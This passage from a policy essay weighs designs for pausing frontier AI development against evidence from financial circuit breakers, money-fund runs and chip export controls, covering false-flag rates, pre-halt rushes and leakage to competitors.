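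The first of these seems the most serious. If nobody can make a convincing case, honest auditors would reject every dangerous model, causing a uniform pause with no end date. There would be no pause if auditors gave in to pressure and approved every model.

Amodei prefers to block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as Lifland quotes him. This fits the opening argument of Amodei's November essay, that the risks of AI depend heavily on how people build it. On that view, a halt should depend on a company's safeguards as well as its model's capabilities. A company with good safeguards could continue, and its competitors would have a reason to copy those safeguards. A compute cap doesn't give them that reason, because it slows careful and careless companies equally. Amodei would also use a waiting period, which doesn't require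 a safety case.

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much several of these measures would delay dangerous AI:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by 6 weeks | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks for AI that fully automates AI research; 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, for the same two |
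| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | About a year |

All of these figures come from the group's own models and have wide uncertainty. The last one is a rough estimate of the delay to an "intelligence explosion", so it measures something slightly different from the others. Even so, the differences are large enough to suggest that cutting research compute would slow progress much more than holding back new models for a few weeks.

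A cap is always in force, so it cannot start too late, but it also restricts research every day, whether or not there is any danger. It would also require difficult judgements. In Larsen and Dean's example, the company trains on 2% of the compute it uses for customers, so the line between serving customers and research is already blurred. Research on making models follow instructions can improve both safety and capability. If the cap is a fixed share of a company's compute, it also allows more research as the company buys more chips. A company that cut its research from 64% to 15% of its compute would be using as much research compute as before once its total compute had grown a little over fourfold. One of Westover's versions avoids this by fixing the cap at 10% of what companies were spending at the end of 2026.

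Westover still wants a science of risk assessment, and thinks assessments should influence how fast AI develops. The dispute is largely about what to do before that science exists. The evidence on capability tests favours a cap in the meantime, since a safety case can be no more reliable than the tests behind it. Slowing every developer would become harder to justify once auditors could tell careful developers from careless ones.

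### How often a flag would be wrong

Even a good test would be wrong most of the times it went off, if dangerous models are rare. All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1% of new models are dangerous. A test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
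| Safe | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

The test flags 585 models, of which 90 are dangerous, so about 15% of the flags are right. It flags 90% of dangerous models and only 5% of safe ones, but safe models are so much more common that they make up most of the flags. The flags would be right more often if a larger share of models were dangerous, reaching about 82% if that share were 20%.

Now suppose six developers each test four safe models a year. Each model has a 95% chance of passing, so the chance that all 24 pass is 0.95²⁴, or about 29%. The chance of at least one false flag is therefore about 71%. On average there would be 1.2 false flags a year.

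### Stopping one company, or all six

At 1.2 false flags a year, a rule that stops only the company whose model failed would cause 1.2 needless company halts a year, and a rule that stops all six companies would cause 7.2. If each halt lasts 30 days and halts from different flags do not overlap, the six companies would lose a combined 36 days a year under the first rule and 216 under the second.

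Suppose that stopping one company for 30 days costs $1 billion. The second rule also stops the other five, which adds $5 billion to the cost of every flag. Since only 15% of flags are right, that comes to about $33 billion for each dangerous model caught. Suppose also that for each model caught, there is a 1 in 10 chance that another developer would otherwise cause a disaster with a similar one. Preventing one such disaster would then cost about $325 billion, so the second rule would be worth it if the disaster would do more damage than that.

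The Covid-19 pandemic cost the world many times that. On these figures, a flag for helping to make biological weapons should stop every company, while a flag for an ability that might cause a few billion dollars of damage should stop only one. The 1 in 10 chance matters as much as the size of the disaster. If the dangerous ability came from something unique to one company's model, that chance would be close to zero, and stopping the others would achieve almost nothing.

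None of this helps with the 10 dangerous models that the test missed. Evaluators could catch more of them with a stricter test. Suppose it catches 99% of dangerous models but flags 20% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 models, it would miss 1 dangerous model instead of 10, but it would also produce 1,485 more false flags, or 165 for each additional dangerous model caught. The stricter test is worth using if a missed model would do more than $165 billion of damage when every flag stops one company, or more than $990 billion when every flag stops all six. A rule that stops everyone therefore puts pressure on evaluators to use a more lenient test, which would miss more dangerous models.

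People who argue about pauses often disagree about these costs more than about the tests. KatjaGrace (*Live disagreements with people around me*, 2026) thinks the stakes of regulating AI too much are tiny compared with those of regulating it too little, and sees little risk that a halt would last for an extremely long time. wolajacy (*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, 2026) expects a pause to scare off investors and stop progress for years, and considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. If a 30-day halt could stop progress for years, $1 billion would greatly understate its cost. A short halt with a fixed end would probably frighten investors less than an open-ended one, so the harm from a false trigger depends partly on how the halt is designed.

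A second test could remove most of the false flags. Suppose the first flag stops only the company concerned, and all six companies stop only if a second, independent test with the same error rates confirms it. Out of 10,000 models, 81 dangerous and about 25 safe ones would fail both tests. About 77% of the confirmed flags would be right, and the chance of needlessly halting all six in a given year would fall from 71% to about 6%. Exchanges do something similar with single stocks, pausing trading only after the price has stayed at its limit for 15 seconds.

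A second test of an AI model might take weeks, though, and the other five companies would keep working meanwhile. The second test would also have to make different mistakes from the first, because if both mistook ordinary security work for an attack, both would flag the same safe model.

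## The rush to act before a halt

A test's error rates hold only if people behave the same way whether or not the test can stop them. When people expect a halt, some rush to act before it begins, and this can cause the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect because the trigger seems to pull the price towards itself.

### Selling early

Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, argued that halts can make prices less stable even when nobody panics. The model has two trading periods. Some traders, such as a fund that has to raise cash, need to trade for reasons unrelated to a share's value. Jian, Zhu and colleagues explain in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that these traders would normally split their orders between the two periods. When the price nears a level that would trigger a halt, they risk being unable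 to trade in the later period, so they trade in the earlier one instead.

Suppose funds need to sell $10 billion of shares today, and every $1 billion they sell in the same hour pushes the index down by 0.1 percentage points. The index is already 6.2% below yesterday's close. If the funds sell half now and half this afternoon, the first sale takes the decline to 6.7%, and the index has time to recover before the second. If they fear a halt at 7% and sell all $10 billion now, the decline reaches 7.2% and trading stops.

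### The fear of being stuck

The traders in Subrahmanyam's model have to trade, but *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) finds a magnet effect among investors who could keep their shares. An earlier draft (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) works through a numerical example.

The example has two groups of investors. Optimists own 90% of the wealth and judge the company's prospects correctly. Pessimists own the other 10% and expect the company's value to grow 2 percentage points a day more slowly than the optimists do. The value typically moves by about 3% a day. If the share price falls by 5%, the market closes for the rest of the day.

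While the market is open, the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares. The pessimists bet on a fall by selling shares they do not own. The price is an average of what the two groups think the company is worth, weighted by their wealth, so it stays close to the optimists' figure.

Optimists who bought shares with borrowed money cannot sell during a halt, and if bad news arrives then, their shares could end up worth less than their debt. So before the halt begins, they sell enough shares to repay everything they owe. The only other investors are the pessimists, who had been betting against the company. They will buy only at a price they consider fair, so the price falls to their valuation, even if they own a small part of the wealth.

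Investors know this in advance, so the optimists begin selling before the price reaches the trigger. A quarter of the way through the day, their selling can push the price 1.2% below where it would be without the halt rule. Three quarters of the way through, the difference is at most 0.3%, because a halt would leave investors stuck for less time.

Prices also swing more near the trigger. Bad news there lowers the value of the company and makes a halt more likely, which moves the price towards the pessimists' valuation, so the same news has a larger effect. Volatility at the trigger reaches 6% a day early in the session and 4.5% late in it, compared with about 3% without the rule. These wider swings make the price more likely to hit the trigger, which is the magnet effect.

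A halt triggered by rising prices has the opposite effect in this model. Fear of being stuck still lowers the price, but this moves it away from the trigger. So a rush brings a halt closer only if it moves what the trigger measures toward the threshold.

Under the model, past data is also a poor guide for choosing a threshold. If regulators halted trading whenever the market fell by 5%, they would get more halts than the number of such falls before the rule, because investors in the earlier period had no halt to fear. Scores from years when AI developers lost nothing by crossing a limit could mislead regulators in the same way.

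To test the model, Chen and colleagues examined trades in a popular S&P 500 futures contract from 2013 to 2020, measuring how far the market was from the nearest halt threshold at each moment. Vereckey reports that as the market neared the threshold, volatility and trading volume rose and sharp falls became more likely. Volatility also rose more steeply close to the threshold. These findings fit the model, but markets are usually volatile after a large fall even when no halt is near, so the pattern alone does not prove that the halt rule caused it.

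Whether investors are better off with halts depends on why they trade. Some trade to pass risks to people more willing to bear them, and a halt leaves them holding those risks. Others trade on mistaken beliefs and lose money on average, so a halt protects them. The 2017 draft concluded that halts make investors worse off by preventing them from sharing risk. The 2024 version concludes that halts can help or hurt investors, depending on which kind of trading matters more. An AI pause would similarly stop some valuable research along with work that developers do only because they underestimate the danger.

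### China's four-day experiment

The CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, fell 45% between June and August 2015. In September the securities regulator asked for opinions on a market-wide halt, and on 4 December it announced that one would take effect on 1 January 2016. If the index moved 5% from its previous close in either direction, trading would stop for 15 minutes. If it moved 7%, the market would close for the day.

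On the first trading day, Monday 4 January, the index had fallen 5% by 1:12 p.m., according to Jian and colleagues. Trading resumed after a 15-minute halt, and at 1:33 the fall reached 7% and the market closed. Trading was heaviest in the final minute, according to Astro Awani's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets*. CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016) reports that regulators defended the rule, saying that it protected investors but needed fine-tuning and that people needed time to adapt to it.

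On Thursday 7 January the index fell 5% by 9:42 a.m., twelve minutes after the market opened. Trading resumed at 9:57 and closed for the day at 9:58. The World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016) put the total trading time at 14 minutes, the shortest trading day on record in China. Late that evening the regulator suspended the rule. It had been in force for four trading days, during which share prices fell 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016).

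The halts probably did not cause the whole fall. Jian and colleagues found no major economic news that week, but Astro Awani mentions weak manufacturing figures and the expected end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. Hong Kong's market, which the rule did not cover, also fell 7%. The rule better explains how fast prices fell after each reopening. DW reported that analysts thought investors were worried about being unable to sell.

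Jian and colleagues looked for the magnet effect in second-by-second prices of index futures by searching for jumps, which are moves too sudden for ordinary volatility to explain. In the ten trading days before the rule began, they found 13 jumps in 2,700 minutes. While the rule was in force, they found 10 in 624 minutes, more than three times the rate, and the jumps were more than twice as large on average. Jumps also became more likely as the index approached the 5% level. Ordinary volatility did not rise near that level, nor did the chance that the next price move would be down.

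They also examined an earlier period that had no halt rule, but in which the index moved far enough that the later rule would have triggered a halt. In that period, jumps did not become more likely as the index neared the 5% level. This is the best evidence that the rule made a difference in China. However, they left out all trading after the first halt each day, so their results cover the approach to 5% and not the better-known move from 5% to 7%.

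*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (Wong, Kong and Li, 2020) also found a magnet effect, both in the index and in individual shares. A few shares were rising towards their own daily price ceilings while the market collapsed. By one measure, the pull of those ceilings was six times as strong when the index came within 3% of a market-wide halt. Investors apparently hurried to buy these shares as well as to sell others.

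### Why American traders held back

By contrast, the World Federation of Exchanges reports in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the American halts of March 2020. The federation represents exchanges, which run these halts, so it has an interest in finding that they work.

The timing of the halts also limits what anyone could find. On three of the four days, trading stopped within six minutes of the opening, so traders had almost no time to rush. 18 March was the only day when trading lasted into the afternoon before the halt.

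*The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied nine halts in six countries that month. Prices moved faster as they approached the limits, as the magnet effect predicts, but in most cases trading volume fell. If sellers had been rushing, volume should have risen. More likely, buyers withdrew, so each sale pushed the price further.

China's two levels were also much closer together than the American ones:

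| Halt | Fall at first level | Fall at second level | Time from reopening to second level |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 27 October 1997 | 4.5% | 7.1% | 24 minutes |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | 6 minutes |
| China, 7 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | 1 minute |
| United States, March 2020 (four days) | 7% | 13% | Not reached |

After the first halt in China, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market for the day. In America in 2020, the market had to fall another six points to trigger the next halt, which would have lasted only 15 minutes. Chen and colleagues' model predicts a weaker rush in the American case because investors fear a short halt less. Ben Jackson, a manager at ASX, Australia's main stock exchange, said in its paper *An Australian perspective on circuit breakers and market quality* that the Chinese levels "were perhaps too low and too close to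 be effective". China's threshold was narrower than America's, but Chen told Vereckey that it should have been wider because Chinese prices normally swing more.

The rush to sell also depends on the kind of investor. Individuals dominate trading in China, and the CFA Institute reports that critics think preventing them from selling makes them more fearful. *The ex ante effects of trade halting rules on informed trading strategies* (Subrahmanyam, 1997) shows that well-informed traders may trade less near a threshold because they want the market to stay open. Only traders whose orders are big enough to affect whether a halt happens, such as large professionals, have this reason to hold back. A person with 200 shares cannot keep the market open by waiting, so they may as well sell.

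Experience could also explain part of the difference. American traders had gone more than 22 years without a market-wide halt. By Thursday 7 January, Chinese investors had seen what happened to people who waited on Monday. The market took one minute to reach the second level that day, compared with six on Monday.

These explanations are hard to test because nobody can rerun the same day without the rule. A market gets close to its threshold only when something has gone badly wrong, and prices would behave strangely on such days even without the rule. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, found mixed results across studies, most of which concern single stocks or futures because market-wide halts are rare. Many early studies also used daily prices, which cannot show what traders do in the last few minutes before a halt.

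Laboratory markets allow a fair comparison of trading with and without a halt. *Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers* (Magnani and Munro, 2018) made this comparison and found that the halt's effect depended on how good the participants' information was. But people in a laboratory have little money at stake.

### When investors fled money market funds

Some of the clearest evidence of a rush comes from outside the stock market. Prime money market funds lend to companies and banks for short periods, and their investors expect to be able to withdraw cash at any time. After investors rushed to withdraw in the 2008 financial crisis, the SEC adopted a rule that took effect in 2016. Under the rule, if less than 30% of a fund's assets could be turned into cash within a week, the fund could suspend withdrawals for up to ten business days, charge a withdrawal fee of up to 2%, or both.

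Every withdrawal could bring the suspension closer. Suppose a fund has $100 million, of which $35 million is easy to turn into cash. If investors withdraw $8 million and the fund pays them from that $35 million, its liquid assets fall to $27 million out of $92 million, or 29.3%. Investors who have not yet withdrawn could now be locked in.

Kara Stein, an SEC commissioner, warned in 2014 that the rule could increase investors' incentive to withdraw. She was right, according to *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021). In two weeks of March 2020, investors withdrew $96 billion from institutional prime funds, about 30% of those funds' assets. Money left faster as a fund's liquid assets approached the rule's 30% threshold.

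Li and colleagues had better comparisons than anyone studying stock markets. In 2008 investors fled the same kind of fund on a similar scale, but there was no rule about suspensions, and withdrawals did not speed up near 30%. In 2020 investors paid no special attention to how much cash a fund could raise within a day. That measure should have mattered more in an emergency, but no suspension was tied to it. Li and colleagues also used the dates on which each fund's loans fell due, which investors' fear could not have changed, and got the same result.

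Only one of the funds fell below 30%, and it did not suspend withdrawals or charge a fee. So the threat of a halt made the run worse even though no fund imposed one.

In July 2023, the SEC repealed the power to suspend withdrawals in this way, removed the link between fees and the 30% level, and made the funds hold more liquid assets instead. Investors no longer need to leave early to avoid being locked in. When withdrawals exceed 5% of an institutional prime fund's assets in a day, the fund must now generally charge departing investors a fee to cover the cost of selling assets to pay them.

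### Chips bought before a deadline

Buyers of AI chips have behaved the same way. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new American export controls. About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 controls, to be delivered in 2023. The other $4 billion was for delivery in 2024.

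The new controls, announced on 17 October, covered the A800 and were due to take effect after 30 days. The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia tried to use that time to deliver some of the 2024 orders early. But on 23 October the US government told Nvidia that the controls on its main data-centre chips applied immediately. The Journal reported that Nvidia might have to cancel more than $5 billion of Chinese orders.

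Buyers were better able to stock up when they knew the date a restriction would take effect. The Netherlands restricted exports of some advanced chipmaking machines, but its main manufacturer, ASML, could keep shipping them until the end of 2023. Bloomberg, using Chinese customs figures, reported that China imported about $1.1 billion of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands that December, roughly ten times as much as a year earlier.

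Chinese companies rushed to buy chips again in the first three months of 2025, ordering at least $16 billion of Nvidia's H20s, according to The Information. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of them in the quarter before the licence requirement took effect in April, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. Fear of a ban was only part of the reason, since demand for AI computing in China had jumped after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January.

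Ordinary purchases can easily look like stockpiling. High-Flyer, the investment firm that founded DeepSeek, built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s in 2021, a year before the first controls. Those chips later helped DeepSeek, but High-Flyer is very unlikely to have bought them to get ahead of controls that nobody had announced.

Selling shares can trigger a market halt automatically, but officials decide when a chip rule takes effect. Large chip orders give them a reason to bring the rule forward, because the orders are a sign that it is about to lose much of its effect. That may be why the American government dropped its 30 days' notice, although it did not publicly explain the change.

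### Models hurried out before a rule

There is much less evidence that developers have rushed to train or release models before a rule began. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models started on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market had two more years to comply. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. If either company had cared much about the extra two years, it would probably have tried to release its model a week earlier.

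The duties mostly covered documentation, copyright and safety procedures, and both companies had already agreed to follow the EU's voluntary code on them. A rule that stopped development would give them far more reason to hurry. A trader who doesn't trade before a 15-minute halt waits 15 minutes, but a developer that hadn't trained its next model before a five-year pause would have to wait five years to do it.

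Developers who expect a pause could start a large training run early, especially if the pause exempted runs already under way. They could shorten safety testing to release a model in time, or have their best models spend the remaining weeks on AI research. They could also publish a model's weights, which nobody can recall. This is one of the most dangerous responses, and even a very short warning leaves time for it, because publishing weights takes hours, while pretraining takes weeks or months.

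A rush could also defeat the purpose of a pause. If six months' notice led developers to do nine months' work in that time, a six-month pause would delay AI by only three months compared with no pause. The extra work would be the most hurried, and so probably the least safe.

### Announced, visible and unannounced pauses

How much people rush before a pause depends on what they know beforehand. When a pause has a fixed date, everyone knows how long they have, and they rush more if that is enough time to finish something valuable. A week's notice would be useless to a company hoping to pretrain a new model, but four months might be enough.

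A pause triggered by a visible threshold has no set date, so people watch the measure, as investors watched the 30% level. If the threshold stops only the developer that crosses it, that developer has a reason to stay just below, as Nvidia did when it designed the A800. If one developer's model can stop everyone, the others cannot avoid the pause by holding back. Like the person with 200 shares, they have a strong incentive to do as much as they can before somebody else crosses the threshold.

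The leading developer is in a different position because its own model would probably be the one to trigger the pause. It might slow down to avoid a pause, like the well-informed traders in Subrahmanyam's later model, who hold back to keep the market open. Or it might cross the threshold on purpose, since a long pause would preserve its lead. An AI trigger would therefore work badly if the leader could choose when to set it off.

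An unannounced halt leaves companies no time to rush. After the US government's letter in June 2026, Anthropic took both models offline within five hours. But surprise works best the first time, because after a few such orders companies would expect another at any moment. They might then always keep their work ahead of schedule, just as Chinese companies order chips before anyone has announced a ban.

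*Trading Halts or Price Limits* (Kim, Yagüe and Yang, 2003) compared visible daily price limits on Spain's stock market, usually 15% from the previous close, with halts that the regulator called at its discretion and that traders could not easily predict. Volatility rose after shares hit their limits but not after the discretionary halts. The gap between buying and selling quotes narrowed after the halts and widened when shares hit the lower limit.

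This favours discretion, but the companies that the regulator halted were larger and more frequently traded than those whose shares hit a limit. The regulator also usually explained its halts, while a share could hit its limit for no clear reason, so the explanation may have helped more than the surprise. For AI, that would mean officials should act without warning but publish their reasons immediately, which the government did not do in June.

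### Which kind of halt causes the bigger rush

A short halt gives a developer a stronger motive to rush beforehand if it targets that developer alone than if it also stops competitors. Suppose one developer leads its nearest competitor by two months. A 30-day halt on the leader alone would cut that lead in half, so the leader has a strong reason to finish important work before the halt begins. If the halt stops both developers, the lead is still two months when they restart, and neither gains much by hurrying.

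In a long uniform pause, by contrast, the leader keeps its advantage for longer. If both developers stop for five years, the leader can sell the better product for all of that time. Before the pause begins, both would therefore spend a lot, the competitor to close the gap and the leader to widen it. Each would also see the other hurrying and hurry more.

Governments cannot negotiate a worldwide pause in secret, so developers would have more warning of one than of a targeted order, which a government can issue overnight. China and the United States would probably talk for months or years before stopping anyone, and every developer could follow the talks in the news. A uniform pause is therefore likely to cause a bigger rush overall, even though each day of it harms a company less than a day of being halted alone.

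Financial markets do not show that either market-wide or targeted halts avoid a rush to act beforehand. The money fund rule applied to one fund at a time, and investors still pulled their money out. *Can Price Limits Help When the Price is Falling?* found that single stocks in Shanghai moved faster towards their daily price limits when they were about to hit them. For market-wide halts, the evidence of a rush is strong in China and weak in the United States.

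A targeted restriction can also cause a rush among companies it does not name. Stein warned that when one fund suspends withdrawals, investors in other funds may fear theirs will be next. If a government halted one developer over an ability that competitors' models would soon have, those competitors might hurry to release their models before they received a similar order. A clear explanation of what the halted company did wrong would reduce this fear.

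### Designs that weaken the rush

A government can make rushing pointless by backdating the pause. For example, it could announce a pause on 1 March that covers every training run begun since 1 January. A developer that starts a run in February after hearing rumours would then gain nothing. But companies might lose money on work that was legal when they began it, so a fair rule would compensate them or let them finish small runs.

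The choice of date also matters for caps on research. Westover's proposal to limit companies to 10% of what they were spending at the end of 2026 gives them a reason to spend more before the year ends. Basing the cap on spending from a few months earlier would remove that reason.

Another approach is to stop first and negotiate later, as Lifland proposes. American developers would have little chance to rush ahead during negotiations. Chinese developers would still have that chance unless their government also ordered a temporary stop, so an American stop alone would solve at most half the problem.

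Rules can also account for what people have stockpiled. The MIRI researchers' draft treaty would monitor chips that companies already own as well as new ones, so buying early would help only a company that could hide its chips. But export controls don't affect chips already in China, which is a large part of why stockpiling works against them.

Gradual limits cause less fear than sudden ones. The SEC replaced a possible lockout of investors with a fee that covers the cost of their leaving, and an AI rule could lower the limit on research compute in steps. The steps should be far enough apart that reaching one does not start a rush to act before the next. The first should be a short stop with a guaranteed end. In Chen and colleagues' model, the price effect was about four times as large when investors faced three quarters of a day without trading as when they faced one quarter.

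A trigger can also use a measure that a rush to act moves less strongly towards the limit, as in the volatility rule that Lera and colleagues proposed. For AI, a rule could depend partly on the quality of a company's safeguards, which would give a company worried about being stopped a reason to improve them. But the company might also rush to look safe, so outsiders would have to check its safeguards.

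Amodei's proposed waiting period has a weakness of this kind. It begins once a company has a significantly more capable model, but a model can be useful before it is finished. Anthropic's staff used Mythos widely while still developing it. A company facing a 60-day wait could use a nearly finished model for AI research and delay declaring it complete. To prevent this, the law could ban such use as soon as a partly trained model outperforms the previous one, which would require evaluators to test models during training.

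## Where activity goes when a halt is partial

When a halt is partial, the people it stops may take their business elsewhere, and competitors it doesn't cover may use the time to get ahead. Exchanges have often experienced this leakage.

### Trading the same stock somewhere else

At 11:32 a.m. on 8 July 2015, a technical fault stopped all trading on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). The halt lasted 3 hours and 38 minutes. Other American exchanges, which trade the same shares, stayed open.

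According to the SEC's *Corporate Stock Trading Volume, Spreads and Depth Before, During and After* (2016), investors still traded $87.3 billion of NYSE-listed shares on the day the NYSE halted trading. That was well within the year's usual range of $65 billion to $126 billion. Investors moved to Nasdaq and other exchanges instead of waiting for the NYSE to reopen.

Trading became more expensive, though. Between 11:24 and 11:43, the average gap between buying and selling quotes for NYSE-listed stocks widened by 47%, or from about 9 cents to 13 cents for a $50 share. The gap for Nasdaq-listed stocks hardly changed, so the outage was probably the cause. The gap widened by the largest percentage for small companies' shares, because NYSE is more often the only exchange with the best quotes for them.

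*When a halt is not a halt* (Chakrabarty, Corwin and Panayides, 2011) studies a more deliberate stop. Between 2002 and 2005, NYSE delayed the opening of some stocks because buy and sell orders were badly out of balance, but investors could still trade those stocks elsewhere. These trades helped the market find a new price, and trading went better once NYSE opened the stock. But trading costs and volatility on the other venues were extremely high during the delays.

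Activity does not always move elsewhere during a partial halt, even when the rules allow it. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) examined 8,896 halts in Europe between April and December 2016. Other venues could keep trading a stock when its main exchange halted it, but trading there fell sharply because investors were waiting for the main exchange to set a price in its reopening auction.

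The length and cause of the stop probably explain the difference. Halts on most of the European exchanges averaged about four minutes, so traders lost little by waiting. The right price was also in doubt during those halts. The NYSE outage lasted hours and had nothing to do with what any company was worth.

A pause in AI development would last much longer than a trading halt, so competitors would have little reason to wait. But some followers depend on the leader, as smaller European trading venues depend on the main exchange. A developer that trains its models on a leader's answers, or copies its published methods, has less to learn from once the leader stops. It can still close most of the gap, but its progress may slow as it nears the leader's level.

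### Trading a different stock

Investors who cannot trade a halted stock may trade a similar one. In *Intraday Rallies and Crashes*, Cui and Gozluklu (2016) looked for this effect in 54 American halts between June 2010 and March 2013. Under the rule at the time, a price move of 10% within five minutes halted trading in the stock for five minutes.

One study identified 740 related stocks that speculators might trade alongside the halted ones. For example, a speculator may have noticed that two banks' shares usually rise and fall together. If one bank's shares jump by 10% and then stop trading, the speculator may buy the other bank's shares, hoping they will catch up.

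During the halts, trading volume and volatility in the related stocks each rose about 14% more than in unrelated stocks with similar prices and company sizes. The gap between bid and ask quotes did not change significantly overall. Volume and volatility rose most when there was news or a rumour about the halted company.

In London, by contrast, *The cross-sectional spillovers of single stock circuit breakers* (Brugler, Linton and colleagues, 2018) found that trading in other stocks became calmer after one stock was halted. The study compared 169 halts with 135 near-halts among 615 stocks in July and August 2011. In a near-halt, a stock's price came within one percentage point of its limit but did not cross it in the next 15 minutes. The study matched each halt with the five near-halts closest to it in date and time of day, then compared trading in all the other stocks over the following 15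 minutes.

After a halt, the other stocks were about 7% less volatile than after a near-halt, and the gap between their quotes was about 1% narrower. The fall in volatility is about a seventh of a standard deviation and only just reaches the usual level of statistical significance. Brugler and colleagues report it as half a standard deviation because they divided a change in the logarithm of volatility by the standard deviation of volatility rather than of its logarithm.

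The two studies disagree about whether a halt makes other stocks more or less volatile. Brugler and colleagues suggest that the American halts came from trouble at particular companies, while London's reflected more general volatility. The studies also made different comparisons. Cui and Gozluklu compared the stocks most closely related to a halted one with unrelated stocks, whereas Brugler and colleagues looked at the average of all other stocks. Both results could be right, because a sudden price jump could unsettle a few related companies while the halt calms the market as a whole.

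The London study better separates the effect of a halt from that of the price move that triggered it. In the American data, trading in the related stocks had already risen by more than 50% just before the halt, so the news or the price move probably caused some of what followed. But Brugler and colleagues warn that their result might not hold in a severe crisis, which their two months of data did not include.

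*The information content of trading halts* (Jiang, McInish and Upson, 2009) found that when the NYSE halted trading in one company, the gap between buy and sell quotes widened for other companies in the same industry. But investors also traded more of those companies' shares and offered to trade more at the best prices.

Within an AI company, the nearest equivalent of a related stock is another kind of research. When Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model, the chips it had set aside could run reinforcement learning or serve customers instead. A rule that stops only pretraining would also push work toward those uses. Regulators would have to see what the company does with the freed chips to know how much the rule slows progress.

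If one company's model is halted, its competitors might hurry to win its customers, or they might relax because they have one less product to beat. The London result slightly supports the second possibility, but a five-minute halt is too short for anyone to build a competing product.

### How a market-wide halt can spread trouble

Stopping every stock at once prevents investors from moving between them, but it has its own danger. *Circuit Breakers and Contagion* (Liu and Zeng, 2018) uses a mathematical model to show how a market-wide halt can make the stocks of unrelated companies move together.

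The model has two stocks and two groups of investors who disagree about the companies' prospects. The value of one company changes gradually, while the value of the other sometimes drops suddenly. News about one company is irrelevant to the value of the other. If the combined price of the two stocks falls by 7%, the market closes for the rest of the day.

Suppose the companies are a bank and a supermarket chain, and both shares start at $100. The market closes if their total falls from $200 to $186. Bad news takes the bank's shares down to $88, so the total is $188. The supermarket is doing as well as ever, but its shareholders may soon be unable to sell, so some sell now. Its price falls to $98, which brings the total to $186 and closes the market.

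A sudden drop in the bank's shares can also close the market before anyone else has time to sell. Investors must still be willing to hold the supermarket's shares at their last price until the market reopens, so that price may have to include a discount. In one of Liu and Zeng's simulations, the unaffected stock fell when the market closed but would have risen without a halt rule.

Near the trigger, bad news about either company makes a closure more likely, which lowers both prices. The two stocks begin to move together, and volatility spreads from one to the other. The combined price also falls faster and is more likely to reach the trigger, which is the magnet effect again.

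Liu and Zeng compared the returns of two groups of stocks every three seconds during the six minutes between China's two halts on 4 January 2016. When one group fell by 1%, the other tended to fall by about 0.78% three seconds later.

This fits the model but supports it only weakly. Bad news about the economy could have hit both groups of stocks. Stocks that trade less often also seem to follow the others on any day, because their latest prices are slightly older. A better test would compare these six minutes with an equally sharp fall in a market that had no halt rule.

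Liu and Zeng recommend replacing the market-wide halt with a separate one for each stock. If each stock in the example stopped after a 10% fall, the bank's shares would stop trading at $90 and the supermarket's would keep trading at $100. The exchange could also set wider limits for companies whose prices normally swing more.

This advice holds only if the companies are unrelated. When a pandemic threatens nearly every company, separate halts could stop trading in hundreds of stocks, one after another, and investors who needed cash would sell whatever they still could.

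If any developer's model could trigger a pause for all AI developers, a careful developer's income would depend on the least careful one. The careful developer's investors would have to worry about failed tests at companies they had not invested in. A pause on all large training runs could also stop the training of a weather-forecasting model because a chatbot had learned to hack.

Liu and Zeng's advice makes sense if one company has failed to protect its model from thieves, but not if the danger comes from methods that every developer uses. Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing is a middle course because it would stop only models similar to one that had failed a test.

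### How long a lead lasts

The best measurements of how soon competitors would overtake a developer that stopped alone compare models that anyone can download with closed models, which customers can reach only through the developer's servers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and that the best downloadable American model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the gap was wider, at six to seven months, for hacking and other cybersecurity work.

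If the leading AI company pauses and a competitor three months behind advances at the leader's earlier pace, the competitor catches up in three months. The leader's closest American competitors are probably less than three months behind, so a company that paused alone could lose its lead within weeks.

These figures cover only publicly available models, and developers often have stronger ones in-house. Benchmarks can also make a follower look closer to the leader than it is if its developer has trained it to do well on them.

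The effect of a pause on the lead is simple to calculate. Multiply the length of the pause by the follower's speed, as a share of the leader's normal speed, and subtract the result from the lead. The table assumes that the leader stops all work on new models:

| Length of pause | 3-month lead, follower at full speed | 3-month lead, follower at half speed | 6.5-month lead, follower at full speed |
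|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 2.5 months ahead | 2.75 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
| 2 months | 1 month ahead | 2 months ahead | 4.5 months ahead |
| 3 months | Level | 1.5 months ahead | 3.5 months ahead |
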